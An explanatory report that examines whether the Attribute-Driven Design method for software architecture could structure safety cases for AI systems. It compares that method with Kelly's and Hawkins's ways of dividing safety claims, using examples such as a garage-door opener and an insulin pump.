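# Attribute-Driven Design as a template for AI safety cases

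## What is a safety case, and why is it hard to write one for an AI system?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies in the nuclear, rail, aviation and oil industries write safety cases to justify running their plants and vehicles, and AI developers have recently begun to adopt the idea. In each field, someone must decide whether a system may go into use, but the claim "the system is safe" is too broad to test. The writer therefore divides it repeatedly until each statement is narrow enough to check, and explains why the narrow statements together justify the broad one.

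Software architects use Attribute-Driven Design to break a system into parts, and it could also guide how to divide a safety case. But it was designed for conventional software, whereas much of an AI system's behaviour comes from training on data.

### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The practice grew out of disasters, of which *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), online guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, defines a safety case as an argument that must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and that holds only for a given application in a given environment.

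Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations*, a NASA working paper of 2008, wrote out a small conventional example. The main claim is that a control system is acceptably safe. Two sub-claims support it:

- The developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every identified hazard.
- They have built the software to the integrity level (a grade of rigour in development) that those hazards call for.

A *claim* is a statement that the case must support, and a *sub-claim* is a narrower statement offered to support it. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as an aircraft pitching down without a command from the pilot, an example from *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). Bloomfield and Rushby treat safety as a property of a whole system in its environment, because whether a state is hazardous depends on the surroundings. They note that the US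 aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

An *argument strategy* is the stated reason why a set of sub-claims supports the claim above them. To support the sub-claim about hazards, Holloway makes a separate claim about each of the three identified hazards and gives *evidence* for each. For one hazard, the claim is that it cannot arise, and the evidence is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. For a catastrophic hazard, the claim is that its probability is below one in a million per year, the most that the developers' targets allow. The evidence is a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from the hazard through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The third hazard is less severe and has a limit of one in a thousand per year,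 also supported by a fault tree analysis. Records of the development process support the sub-claim about software.

All of this depends on *context*, which includes the meaning of "acceptably safe", the hazards considered, and the probabilities that are tolerable. Context also includes the *operating conditions*, which are the inputs, users and surroundings for which the author claims the case holds. Some statements have no support. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a paper on how AI developers can support claims about their systems, classes any claim asserted without justification as an assumption.

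Holloway's example is in prose, but most authors draw their arguments. One notation for doing this is Goal Structuring Notation, developed at the University of York in the early 1990s and publicly defined in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Claims, which the notation calls goals, go in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms, and references to evidence in circles. One kind of arrow connects a claim to whatever supports it, and another connects it to its context. Branches may merge but never loop, so no claim can support itself. The drawing helps readers see which parts of the argument to question. For example, the Club prints a close variant of the control-system example and remarks that a reader could fairly ask whether the integrity levels in it suit the hazards.

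The other common style is Claims, Arguments and Evidence, or CAE, from the British safety consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, an argument as a description of the approach to supporting the claim, and evidence as a reference to a report or document. An author may leave out the argument and connect a claim directly to its support where the approach is straightforward or the intended readers know it well.

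### What changes when part of the system is learned

A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. In an image classifier or a large language model, for example, a training program adjusts internal numbers until the outputs fit the data. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, covers three difficulties in arguing that such a component is safe.

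Nobody has written down the AI system's full intended behaviour. The designers' requirement may be only "identify humans within an image", and the training data then serve as the real specification. Adelard points out that people who could state the right output for every possible input could probably build the function without AI.

Evidence about a learned component is also statistical. Engineers can rarely follow how a trained model gets from an input to an output, so they mostly test its outputs and measure an error rate on a sample.

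Retraining is another difficulty because it changes the component. Even the order of the training data can affect the resulting model, and Adelard expects that any change to the data or the training process will probably mean validating the whole model again.

Much of the evidence in the control-system example is unavailable or weaker for an AI system. Formal verification checks a program against a specification, and a learned component has no complete specification. Fault tree analysis requires knowing how a fault in one place causes a failure in another, but nobody can currently trace a flaw in the training data to a particular wrong output. Records of a careful development process are also weaker evidence. In conventional software, each phase catches faults from earlier phases, but Adelard thinks this is unlikely to work for most machine-learning models.

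Bloomfield and Rushby reach much the same view from experience with aircraft and other critical systems. Both works recommend basing the argument less on the learned component and more on the system around it, for example on a simple guard that checks the component's outputs and that engineers understand thoroughly. That helps, but the safety case still needs claims about the component itself because, as Adelard observes, a system that is almost never right is unlikely to be worth deploying however safely it fails.

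A safety case is harder to write for a general-purpose model because its developers usually do not know where customers will use it, so they cannot list the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the application developers must list them instead.

### What "verifiable" means

Dividing a claim into sub-claims helps only if someone can check them. In this report, a sub-claim is *verifiable* if a stated procedure could show it false before or during use. The procedure might be a test, a proof or an inspection of records before use, or a monitor during use that compares the system's behaviour with a fixed limit.

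If a model looks for cracks in photographs of a concrete structure, the claim "The model is good at finding cracks" is not verifiable, because no result would clearly count against it. "The model never misses a crack" is verifiable but almost certainly false. Adelard warns that a learned component will get some inputs wrong and so will fail any requirement written in absolutes. A workable requirement specifies the range of inputs and the acceptable level of performance. Such claims fit easily into a safety case because a claim may itself state a probability, as Rushby (2024) notes in a summary of one approach to assurance.

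The author might instead write that the model misses at most 1 in 100 cracks longer than five millimetres in photographs from the inspection robot's own camera. To test this, they could photograph 1,000 such cracks, chosen at random, and reject the claim if the model misses 19 or more. If the claim were true, a result that bad would occur less than once in a hundred tries. Without a rejection rule, a claim about rates is hardly better than "good at finding cracks", since any disappointing result could be bad luck.

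This is a weak condition, on purpose. A verifiable sub-claim may be false, and it may still be false after surviving its procedure.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out an argument that a model lacks dangerous cyberattack abilities, similarly tells authors to refine claims until they are specific enough for evidence to substantiate them. Feakins and colleagues object that one claim in that template, that the system poses "no risk of novel Cyberattack", rests on evidence with no argument in between. CAE allows this where the reasoning is obvious, but it is hard to see how it could be obvious here, because any body of evidence is finite and "no risk" covers everything an attacker might try.

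### What a design method might contribute

Attribute-Driven Design comes from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The architect first identifies the *architectural drivers*, which are the requirements important enough to shape the system's structure. The architect then breaks the system into parts by repeatedly choosing design measures that meet those requirements. Many drivers concern *quality attributes*, which are measurable properties beyond the system's basic function, such as availability, security or response time. The architect writes these requirements as six-part testable scenarios and meets them with *tactics*, which are individual design measures, each chosen for its effect on one attribute. For example, a periodic signal that detects a crashed process is a tactic for availability.

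As a template for safety cases, Attribute-Driven Design could help developers find claims, link those claims to the design, and ensure that the sub-claims together establish the main claim.

Help in finding claims would be valuable, because industry already knows how to check a list of claims, at least for conventional software, and the fatal mistakes have been omissions from the list. After the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's report found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Hawkins quotes his complaint that the philosophy of safety cases was clear but practical guidance on constructing one was scarce. In civil aviation, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The failures were in the requirements themselves.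 In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, the developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

Feakins and colleagues find that most safety cases for advanced AI do not link their claims to the system's design. They argue that these cases present a system as safe because its developers tested it at the end and found nothing wrong, though they concede that some of the AI papers briefly mention earlier stages. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, of which testing is only one part. If a test result is not linked to the design, a reader cannot tell which feature of the system produced it, or whether the result would still hold if that feature were removed. The Ministry of Defence wants the safety case to begin at the concept stage and influence the design, and ASEMS requires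 that engineers can trace every derived safety requirement to its source.

ASEMS also requires evidence that the derived requirements are sufficient to meet the ones above them. The notations offer little help with this, because drawing two sub-claims under a claim only asserts that they are enough. SCSC cautions that using the notation does not establish that the argument is true. Specialists disagree about how strongly sub-claims must support the claim above them. Bloomfield and Rushby generally want the sub-claims to entail the claim, so that it cannot be false if they are all true, and they add a side-claim where one is needed to close a gap. Hawkins regards most safety arguments as inductive, which means that they make the conclusion probable without proving it.

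Even on the looser view, it is useful to write the side-claim down. In the control-system example, the side-claim would be that the three identified hazards are the only credible ones. Holloway takes this list from an earlier hazard analysis as context and does not defend it in the argument. A fourth credible hazard would be a *defeater*, a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them might be wrong. It would undermine the main claim while leaving both sub-claims true as written.

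## How does Attribute-Driven Design break a system into parts?

An architect using Attribute-Driven Design starts by treating the whole system as a single element that must meet all the requirements. They divide it into smaller elements, give each a share of the requirements, and then divide those elements in the same way. The result is a coarse plan that leaves the detailed design of each part for later.

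### Where the method came from

The Software Engineering Institute published Attribute-Driven Design in 2000 as the Architecture Based Design method and renamed it around 2001 because of a trademark problem. An early form appears in *Designing the Architecture*, part of the 2003 edition of a textbook by Bass, Clements and Kazman. Practitioners then asked for a version that was easier to learn and apply, and *Attribute-Driven Design (ADD), Version 2.0* (Wojcik, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006) rearranged the method into eight steps.

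Version 3.0 followed about a decade later. *ADD 3.0*, a set of slides on the revision, lists what the designers of version 3.0 disliked about version 2.0. Architects had to choose which element to divide before they chose the requirements to work on, although they usually know those requirements when they begin. Version 2.0 gave them only patterns and tactics to build with, whereas working architects also use ready-made software frameworks and reference architectures. It also had no separate steps for documentation and analysis.

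In version 3.0, the architect selects the requirements first and then the elements to refine. The architect can also use components that someone else has developed, which matters for AI because many companies build their systems around a model they did not train. Each pass ends with the architect analyzing whether the design has achieved the goal of that pass. Cervantes and Kazman (2024) still teach this version in *Designing Software Architectures*.

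### What the architect starts with

Wojcik and colleagues distinguish three kinds of input:

- Functional requirements state what the system must do, such as notifying operators when the temperature of a reactor core changes.
- Design constraints are decisions that someone has already made, for example that the system must run on both Windows and Unix.
- Quality-attribute requirements state how well the system must do something, such as recovering from a processor crash within one second.

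Some requirements fit more than one category. A requirement that users prove their identity could be classed as functional or as a security requirement. Wojcik and colleagues think sorting the requirements correctly matters less than collecting them all before design begins.

Quality-attribute requirements need the most preparation because people tend to state them vaguely. *System Quality Attributes*, another part of the textbook, gives the example of calling a system "modifiable", which is meaningless because every system is easy to change in some ways and hard in others. The architect must specify a particular change, the circumstances in which someone makes it, and an acceptable cost.

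A *quality-attribute scenario* records this information in six parts. The table shows two vague wishes rewritten as scenarios. The first is the textbook's example of modifiability, and the second comes from its garage-door example.

| Part | What it records | "The screen should be easy to change" | "The door should not close on anyone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of stimulus | Who or what causes the event | A developer | A person or object under the door |
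| Stimulus | The event | The developer wants a blue background | The door opener detects the obstacle |
| Environment | The conditions at the time | Design time | The door is coming down |
| Artifact | The part of the system affected | The code | The door opener |
| Response | What should happen | The developer makes and tests the change, with no side effects | The door halts or reopens |
| Response measure | How to test the response | In less than three hours | Within 0.1 second |

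The response measure makes the scenario testable, but a testable scenario can still leave out the dangerous case. The garage-door scenario begins when the opener *detects* an obstacle, so an opener that never detected anything would satisfy it. None of the other door scenarios printed in the textbook covers a missed obstacle, although the textbook mentions that the real products had dozens of scenarios.

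For each attribute, the textbook has a table of possible values for all six parts, which architects can use as a checklist to help avoid such gaps. For availability, the possible stimuli include a component that fails to respond, one that crashes, and one that responds at the wrong time or with the wrong value. An architect who went through this list for the garage door would probably ask what happens when the sensor reports nothing. The textbook allows duplicate scenarios because they are easy to remove, whereas omitting an important requirement may have serious consequences.

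The scenarios come from stakeholders, the people with an interest in the system, such as customers, users and operators. *Integrating the Quality Attribute Workshop (QAW) and the Attribute-Driven Design (ADD) Method* (Nord, Wood and Clements, 2004) describes a workshop in which stakeholders brainstorm scenarios, merge similar ones and vote on their priority. The organisers then write out each of the top scenarios in six parts.

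### The eight steps

The steps of version 2.0 are as follows.

1. Confirm that there is enough information about the requirements. The stakeholders must already have ranked them by importance to the business or mission, and the architect returns any unranked ones. Work can begin with an incomplete set, provided that the architect marks the decisions that rest on tentative requirements and is prepared to revise them.

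2. Choose an element to divide. On the first pass, the only candidate is the whole system. Later, the architect might choose the riskiest element, or one that the available staff have the skills to build.

3. Identify the candidate architectural drivers. The architect ranks the requirements a second time, now by their likely effect on the structure. If both rankings use high, medium and low, each requirement falls into one of nine groups. The architect selects five or six requirements from the top. If more than that rank high on both scales, the project may be at risk, and Wojcik and colleagues suggest renegotiating the priorities. The selected requirements are only candidates, because later analysis may show that one of them has no effect on the structure or that the architect has overlooked one that does.

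4. Choose a design concept, which means the main types of element and the relationships between them. The architect first lists the concerns behind each driver. For availability, these might be preventing faults, detecting them and recovering from them. For each concern, the architect lists alternative *patterns*, which are reusable arrangements of elements, and estimates the figures that distinguish them, such as how long a restart takes. The architect then draws up a table with the patterns across the top, the drivers down the side, and advantages and disadvantages in the cells. They choose the patterns that together come closest to satisfying all the drivers, and add tactics where the patterns fall short. Finally, they evaluate the design against the drivers, if necessary with models, experiments, simulations or formal analysis.

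5. Create the elements and assign responsibilities to them. Some responsibilities come with the pattern. If one element sends regular signals to check that another is running, for example, the first must send them and the second must reply. The other responsibilities come from the parent element, and the architect distributes all of them among its children. By the end, a sequence of responsibilities in the children must account for every functional requirement on the parent. The architect may also split a child whose tasks call for different qualities, such as collecting sensor data in real time and sending a summary later.

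6. Define the interfaces. An interface here is more than a list of the operations that other software can call. It records what each element *provides* to the others and what it *requires* from them, which may include error handling and quality-attribute requirements. To find these dependencies, the architect traces each functional requirement through the elements and notes what information one produces and another consumes.

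7. Verify and refine the requirements, and make them constraints on the children. The architect checks that every requirement and constraint on the parent has gone to at least one child. They then turn each child's responsibilities into functional requirements and adjust its quality-attribute requirements as necessary.

8. Return to step 2 and choose another element.

The architect makes all the design decisions in steps 4 to 6, but the ranking in step 3 strongly influences them because the less important requirements must fit within a structure the architect chose for the drivers. According to the textbook, this is a significant difference from other design methods. Designing for the drivers first keeps the problem small enough to solve, but copying this approach unchanged into a safety case would be risky, since stakeholders might rank a rare but catastrophic hazard low.

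### One pass through the garage-door example

The textbook demonstrates the method on a garage-door opener. It uses the 2003 steps, which follow nearly the same order as those of version 2.0. People operate the door with a switch, a remote control or a home information system, which can also diagnose problems with the opener. The architecture has to serve a whole line of products. Four scenarios are the drivers:

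- The controls differ between products, and the architect should be able to derive each product's architecture directly from the shared one.
- The processors also differ, with the same condition.
- If the opener detects an obstacle while the door is coming down, the door must halt or reopen within 0.1 second.
- The home information system must be able to diagnose and administer the opener, using a protocol specific to the product.

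A limit of 0.1 second will shape the design because a garage door has a lot of inertia and, in a mass market, a less powerful processor saves a substantial amount of money. The architect has to examine the mechanics of the door and the speed of the possible processors to recognize this.

Performance and modifiability are the critical attributes here. For modifiability, the architect puts the user interface, the communication and the sensors into separate modules, so that a change to one doesn't affect the others. For performance, the architect makes the urgent computations as efficient as possible and schedules them to meet their deadlines. Together, these tactics give a pattern that separates urgent computations from the rest.

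The architect then creates the modules. Detecting an obstacle and halting the door belongs with the urgent computations because it has a deadline, while ordinary raising and lowering does not. There are seven modules in all: user interface, raising and lowering, obstacle detection, communication, sensors and actuators, scheduler, and diagnosis. (An actuator is a device, such as a motor, that moves something.)

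Finally, the architect assigns each driver to modules:

| Driver | Modules that receive it |
|---|---|
| Different controls | User interface |
| Different processors | All seven |
| Halting within 0.1 second | Scheduler and obstacle detection |
| Remote diagnosis | Diagnosis and communication |

This pass leaves much undecided, including the algorithm for detecting obstacles. According to the textbook, the result is detailed enough to divide the work on a large system among teams. For a small system like this one, the architect can go straight to the next pass.

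### The method divides the system, not the attributes

In Attribute-Driven Design, the architect divides the system into parts that correspond only loosely to individual attributes. The architect chooses each tactic for its effect on a particular attribute, but judges each division against several attributes at once. In the garage-door example, the scheduler exists for performance, but it must also avoid features that only one processor supports, which is a modifiability requirement.

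The table in step 4 exists because a pattern that helps with one driver often harms another. The textbook's example is an interpreter, a program that reads and carries out instructions while the system is running. It makes functions easy to add or change, but it slows the system down. An architect who considered only modifiability would use an interpreter everywhere, but if the system must also meet a deadline, the architect might use one in a single portion of the system and other tactics elsewhere.

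A safety case that copied these divisions would therefore have branches about components, each with claims about several attributes, rather than a separate branch for each attribute, such as security or reliability.

### Allocating a requirement does not prove that the design meets it

Wojcik and colleagues introduce step 7 as verifying that the decomposition "meets" the requirements. But the only check they list is that each requirement on the parent is assigned to at least one child, and a design can pass that check without meeting the requirements.

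In the garage door example, the architect has assigned the 0.1-second limit to the scheduler and the obstacle-detection module. Suppose the scheduler starts the detection code within 20 milliseconds of a signal from the sensor, and the detection code decides to stop the door within another 30. Both modules are within their limits. But the command to the motor must go through the sensor-and-actuator module, which may be busy with an ordinary command to lower the door. If that module takes 60 milliseconds to respond, the total is 110 milliseconds, and the door has not yet begun to slow down.

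The textbook notes that the two sections may compete for the sensor-and-actuator module and calls for a mechanism to coordinate them, but it does not assign any of the deadline to that module. Saying that the scheduler must guarantee the obstacle detector meets its deadlines, whatever the cause of a delay, mostly restates the original requirement, and someone must still show that the scheduler can do this.

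To prove that the design meets the requirement, the architect would need a time limit for every stage between the sensor's signal and the halted door, including the door's movement. The limits would have to total no more than 0.1 second. The architect would also need to show that nothing else could delay the response. In a safety case, that would be one of Bloomfield and Rushby's side-claims.

The textbook acknowledges that the method leaves much to later steps. If the architect passes a constraint to a single child, whether the design satisfies it depends on how they later divide that child. If several children share the constraint, it also depends on how well they work together. The verification step has the modest purpose of making sure that "nothing important was forgotten" and preparing the children for further division.

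Hofmeister, Kruchten and colleagues (2007), in *A general model of software architecture design derived from five industrial approaches*, interpret the same step more generously, as verifying that the children can *collectively* satisfy the requirements. They explain that this is difficult to establish one component at a time because most of a system's operations involve several components, and the design of a single component cannot guarantee the quality of those operations.

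Other parts of the method come closer to such a check. In step 4 of version 2.0, the architect evaluates the design against the drivers, but before assigning responsibilities or defining interfaces. In version 3.0, the architect analyzes the design at the end of each pass, when there is more of it to examine. The Software Engineering Institute has a separate procedure, the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, for evaluating a finished architecture.

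Checking the allocation is still useful because it catches requirements that nobody is responsible for. But a safety case that relied on this check alone would show only that someone was responsible for each hazard.

### How well does the method work?

There is little measured evidence that the method works. Wojcik and colleagues report successful uses of it before 2006 but give no figures. Hofmeister and colleagues compared the activities and documents of five design methods, but not the quality of the resulting systems.

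Two recent trials used language models to carry out ADD's steps. In *An LLM-assisted approach to designing software architectures using ADD*, Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 a written description of ADD 3.0, ranked requirements, and an instruction to pause for review after each step. They included the description because they had found that models tend to invent steps when asked to recall the method. They accepted most of the model's decisions and made only a few corrections, to see what it would produce largely by itself.

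In one experiment, the model designed a hotel pricing system for which Cervantes and Kazman had already published a partial design. The two designs were broadly similar. For example, both divided the system into small independent services, though the researchers note that such choices are very common.

In another experiment, the model designed a system for selling event tickets, and two professional architects from the same company reviewed the result in a 90-minute meeting. They considered eight drivers:

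| | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Architect 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Six of these drivers were functional requirements, such as payment processing. The other two were quality-attribute scenarios. Both architects judged that the design partly satisfied the scenario for many people buying tickets at once and did not satisfy the one for recovery from failure.

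The recovery scenario shows that a design can assign a requirement to components without satisfying it. The model had assigned recovery to components inside individual services, so a component of the payment service would switch the system to a backup region. The architects rejected this because recovery should be a responsibility of the system as a whole. The design also largely omitted a venue management system that appeared in the diagram of the system's surroundings.

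The researchers also asked the model to design the hotel system without the method, using three different prompts. The results were less detailed, and two contained the same mistake about how other systems obtain prices. Cervantes and colleagues conclude that the method makes a significant difference. They may be right, but the experiment cannot isolate the method's effect, because the version with the method also had a plan for the passes and opportunities for human correction. The researchers also report only one design for each prompt. Cervantes and Kazman also wrote the book on version 3.0. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is now an old model, so the ratings are a poor guide to what current models could do.

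Waseem, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *TimeArch*, built a larger system around version 3.0. Some AI agents write the requirements and designs, others criticise them, and a human architect must approve each stage. The team evaluated the system themselves on several kinds of software, including transport systems and mobile applications. They did not compare the results with those of an architect using an ordinary language model, so the trial shows that the process can run but not that it improves designs.

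TimeArch uses fixed rules to check that every driver traces back to a requirement and that every recorded design decision refers to a driver. Judging the design itself was harder, and the quality scores and the severity of the risks sometimes changed when the team ran TimeArch repeatedly on the same input. Waseem and colleagues found that some of its checks were better at spotting missing items and broken links than at assessing whether the architecture was sound.

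## How are safety claims usually broken down, and does the design loop match?

Safety case writers already have their own loop, which Tim Kelly devised at the University of York in the late 1990s. SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) teaches it as the six-step method. It resembles Attribute-Driven Design in outline, because the writer starts with one broad item and divides it repeatedly, but that item is a claim rather than a system.

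### Kelly's six steps

SCSC demonstrates the method on a fictional automated press in a factory.

1. Identify the claim to support. For the press, the claim is that it is acceptably safe to operate in a particular plant.

2. Define the basis of the claim. The author refers to documents that describe the press, its operation and the plant.

3. Identify a strategy. The author of the press argument chooses two: to address every identified operating hazard, and to show that the press complies with every applicable standard and regulation.

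4. Define the basis of the strategy. The author lists the hazards and the standards, records any assumptions, and justifies the strategy if readers might doubt it.

5. Elaborate the strategy. The author writes a claim for each item on the lists. The press has three hazards: the plunger could trap an operator's hands, and the drive machinery could trap their hands or their upper body. Each new claim goes back to step 1.

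6. Cite the evidence. Once a claim is narrow enough, the author refers directly to the evidence for it, and that branch ends.

Some branches of the argument are longer than others. The claim that the drive machinery will not trap anyone's hands rests on two further claims, that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts, and that the press halts safely if someone tampers with the cage. An inspection report supports the first, but the second needs further argument.

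Authors often find, after breaking down most of the argument, that the evidence doesn't cover a claim. If they cannot get more evidence, SCSC tells them to weaken the claim until the evidence supports it, then work back up and revise every claim that depended on it. Suppose the inspector had looked at the cage around the motor and clutch but not the belts. The author could then claim only that the cage protects people from the motor and clutch, not that the whole hazard had been dealt with.

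### Hawkins adds a pause after each cycle

Hawkins keeps Kelly's steps but adds a check after each division of a claim. The person writing the safety case looks for ways the argument so far could be wrong, decides how to answer each one, and makes the necessary changes before dividing the next claim. People who did not write the case review it from time to time. Once the system is in use, its operators watch for evidence against the case and update it.

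Hawkins's example is an infusion pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. A design document defines the pump, and a user's guide defines routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the developers have reduced the risk from every hazard to as low as reasonably practicable. Their hazard log lists three: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The main claim is therefore divided into three claims, one for each hazard.

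Before going further, the author finds five challenges:

- The design document might not describe the pump as manufactured. The author answers with an argument about the engineers who wrote the document, the people who reviewed it and the way the company manages changes to it.
- Someone might modify the pump and make it unsafe. The developers reject this challenge because their tests before release show that the pumps are tamper-proof.
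- Hospital staff might use the pump in ways that the guide does not cover. The author answers with an argument about training and independent audits.
- The hazard log might be incomplete. The author defends the process that produced it, and also requires a way for users to report new hazards.
- Reports from earlier infusion pumps describe allergic reactions to the materials, which are not in the log. The developers add this hazard to the log, and the author adds a fourth claim to the argument.

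These answers belong to different kinds of argument, which Hawkins keeps separate. The *risk argument* contains only claims with a direct role in the causal chain leading to a hazard, such as the four claims about the pump's hazards. A *confidence argument* gives reasons to trust part of the risk argument, for example that competent people compiled the hazard log. An *operational argument* concerns what people must do while the system is in use. The audit reports and training records that support the operational argument will not exist until hospitals have the pumps. Mixing these arguments tends to produce long documents in which readers lose sight of the risks.

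Adelard has long distinguished claims about a system's behaviour from claims about the quality of its safety case. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, proposes a separate tree of claims for each.

The pause is useful in this example because it exposes a missing hazard before anyone has developed the lower levels. But the allergy was discovered because other pumps had already caused it. Asking whether the log was complete would not have revealed it by itself, and developers of a new kind of system have fewer past accidents to consult. Hawkins invented both the argument and the challenges to it, and he says the method still needs trials on more complex systems and by developers who did not help create it.

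### Five building blocks

Kelly's method leaves the choice of strategy to the author. In the claims-arguments-evidence style, the author can choose from five *building blocks*, which *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derived from the structure of real cases. The table applies each block to the infusion pump, with invented figures.

| Block | What the author does | Example | Condition for a valid step |
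|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Adequately safe" becomes "every risk is as low as reasonably practicable" | The precise claim captures what the vague one meant |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into several | One claim for each hazard | The list includes every credible hazard, and the claims cover combinations of them |
| Substitution | Supports a claim with an equivalent or more useful one | A claim about production pumps rests on a claim about a prototype | The pumps are alike in every way that affects the result |
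| Calculation | Works out a claim from other claims | The rate of unnoticed overdoses follows from the failure rates of the pump and its alarm | The failures are independent, or the author allows for any connection |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | A test report shows that doses were within 5% of the setting in 500 runs | Often none, because the claim only states what the report contains |

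The calculated risk can be far too low if the conditions don't hold. If a pump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving an overdose in a year, and its alarm independently misses 1 overdose in 100, the chance of an unnoticed overdose that year is 1 in 100,000. But if a single software fault could both cause the overdose and silence the alarm, the chance might be close to 1 in 1,000.

Authors can record such a condition as a side-claim, which needs support like any other claim. Any of the five blocks can have a side-claim, including evidence incorporation. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), a summary of their version of the style, Bloomfield and Rushby expect most steps to have one. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they treat the side-claim as optional but think these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

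Their example comes from software testing. Engineers run tests and record how much of the program the tests exercised. A claim that reports this coverage is easy to accept. In the safety case, that claim then supports a more useful one, that the program contains no unreachable code. Substituting one claim for the other might require the engineers to have measured coverage on the code the machine executes rather than on the source code.

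Bloomfield and Rushby have since added a sixth block, the *exact defeater*, in which the author states the precise opposite of a claim and then refutes it.

The blocks show an author how to divide a claim validly, but not which division to choose. An author could divide the pump's case by hazard, component or stage of use, and each would be a decomposition. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) object that Bloomfield and Rushby's approach has no standard way to ensure that an author covers everything relevant. They divide their own case by phase of development, and within each phase they work through six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Attribute-Driven Design could instead fill this gap with divisions that follow the structure of the system.

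### The two loops side by side

The table compares the eight steps of version 2.0 with Kelly's steps and Hawkins's additions.

| Design step | Closest step in the argument | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that there is enough information about the requirements | State the main claim and define its terms | Partial: the author must also say where the claim holds |
| 2. Choose an element to divide | Choose a claim to support | Close |
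| 3. Identify the drivers | None: the hazard log decides which claims are necessary | Poor |
| 4. Choose a design concept | Choose a strategy and state its basis | Close, but only the architect has to compare alternatives |
| 5. Create elements and assign responsibilities | Write the sub-claims | Close |
| 6. Define interfaces | None in Kelly's steps | Partial, through an optional part of the notation |
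| 7. Verify and refine the requirements | None in Kelly's steps, but authors who work upwards from evidence make a similar check | Partial |
| 8. Repeat | Repeat until every claim rests on evidence | Close, but the architect stops sooner |
| None | Cite evidence for each of the lowest claims | None |
| None | Look for challenges and answer them | None |
| None | Write confidence and operational arguments | None |
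| None | Obtain an independent review | None within the loop |
| None | Monitor the system in use and update the case | None |

The two processes match most closely in the middle of the loop, where an architect chooses a pattern and creates elements, and a safety case author chooses a strategy and writes sub-claims. Authors could adopt the architect's practice of comparing several options before choosing one. In Kelly's method, an author has to find only one strategy that works, and justifies it only if readers might object. An author who compared dividing a claim by hazard with dividing it by component would have to explain the choice, and might discover that the chosen division hides interactions between components.

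Interfaces have a better counterpart in safety cases than Kelly's six steps suggest. SCSC allows authors to split the argument of a large safety case into modules. A module's interface lists the claims it supports, the claims that need support from elsewhere, and the context in which they hold. This is much like an architect's record of what an element provides and requires. An author who uses a claim from another module also asserts that the two modules' contexts are consistent. For example, if one team showed that an alarm works in a quiet room, another team could not use that claim in an argument about a noisy ward.

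SCSC's instructions for building an argument upwards from existing evidence include a check similar to the architect's in step 7. Each time authors add a higher claim, they check whether the claims below it give it enough coverage and support. This is stricter than the architect's check, which confirms that every requirement has been assigned to some element, and it would be a sensible replacement in a template for safety cases.

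The loops also end at different points. An architect can stop when the plan is detailed enough for others to complete, but a safety case author who stopped there would have a list of unsupported claims. The architect may have produced useful evidence, such as a simulation of response times, but the design loop has no step for connecting it to a safety claim.

### A design and an argument have different parts

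Some design decisions turn easily into claims. Once the designer of the press decides to put a cage around the machinery, the safety case author can claim that the cage is there and keeps hands out. To keep claims matched to the design, Bishop and colleagues suggest writing each claim in terms of things visible at one level of the design. At the interface between a safety system and a power plant, for example, the claim might be that the system signals a shutdown whenever any two temperature readings exceed a limit. The author could support this with tests at that level, or with narrower claims about the components, such as the accuracy of a sensor input.

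Other claims do not correspond to any component. No module of the infusion pump trains nurses or keeps the design document up to date. An author who derived claims only from the architect's list of elements would miss these, so they have to come from elsewhere, such as Hawkins's search for challenges.

The safety argument also has to influence the design. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, retells how a plant at the Sellafield nuclear site was designed. The designers completed a firm proposal before passing it to the safety department, which found hazards so significant that nobody could write a convincing safety case. An expensive redesign had other serious problems. Only the third redesign, in which the designers treated the safety case as part of the requirements, was acceptable. According to Kelly, people who start the safety case late must defend whatever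 design they receive, often by relying on estimated probabilities where a protective design feature would have been more convincing.

The difference in output therefore doesn't prevent the design loop from serving as a template, if the two loops run together. When an author cannot support a claim, the team can then change the system or weaken the claim.

### A handful of drivers does not cover every hazard

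The mismatch over drivers is more serious. Architects choose drivers partly for their effect on the structure, but a severe hazard may have no such effect. For example, an allergic reaction to the pump's materials could badly harm a patient, but the designers would deal with it by choosing a different plastic, without changing the software's structure. The architect would be right to leave this hazard off the list of drivers, but the author of the safety case must include it.

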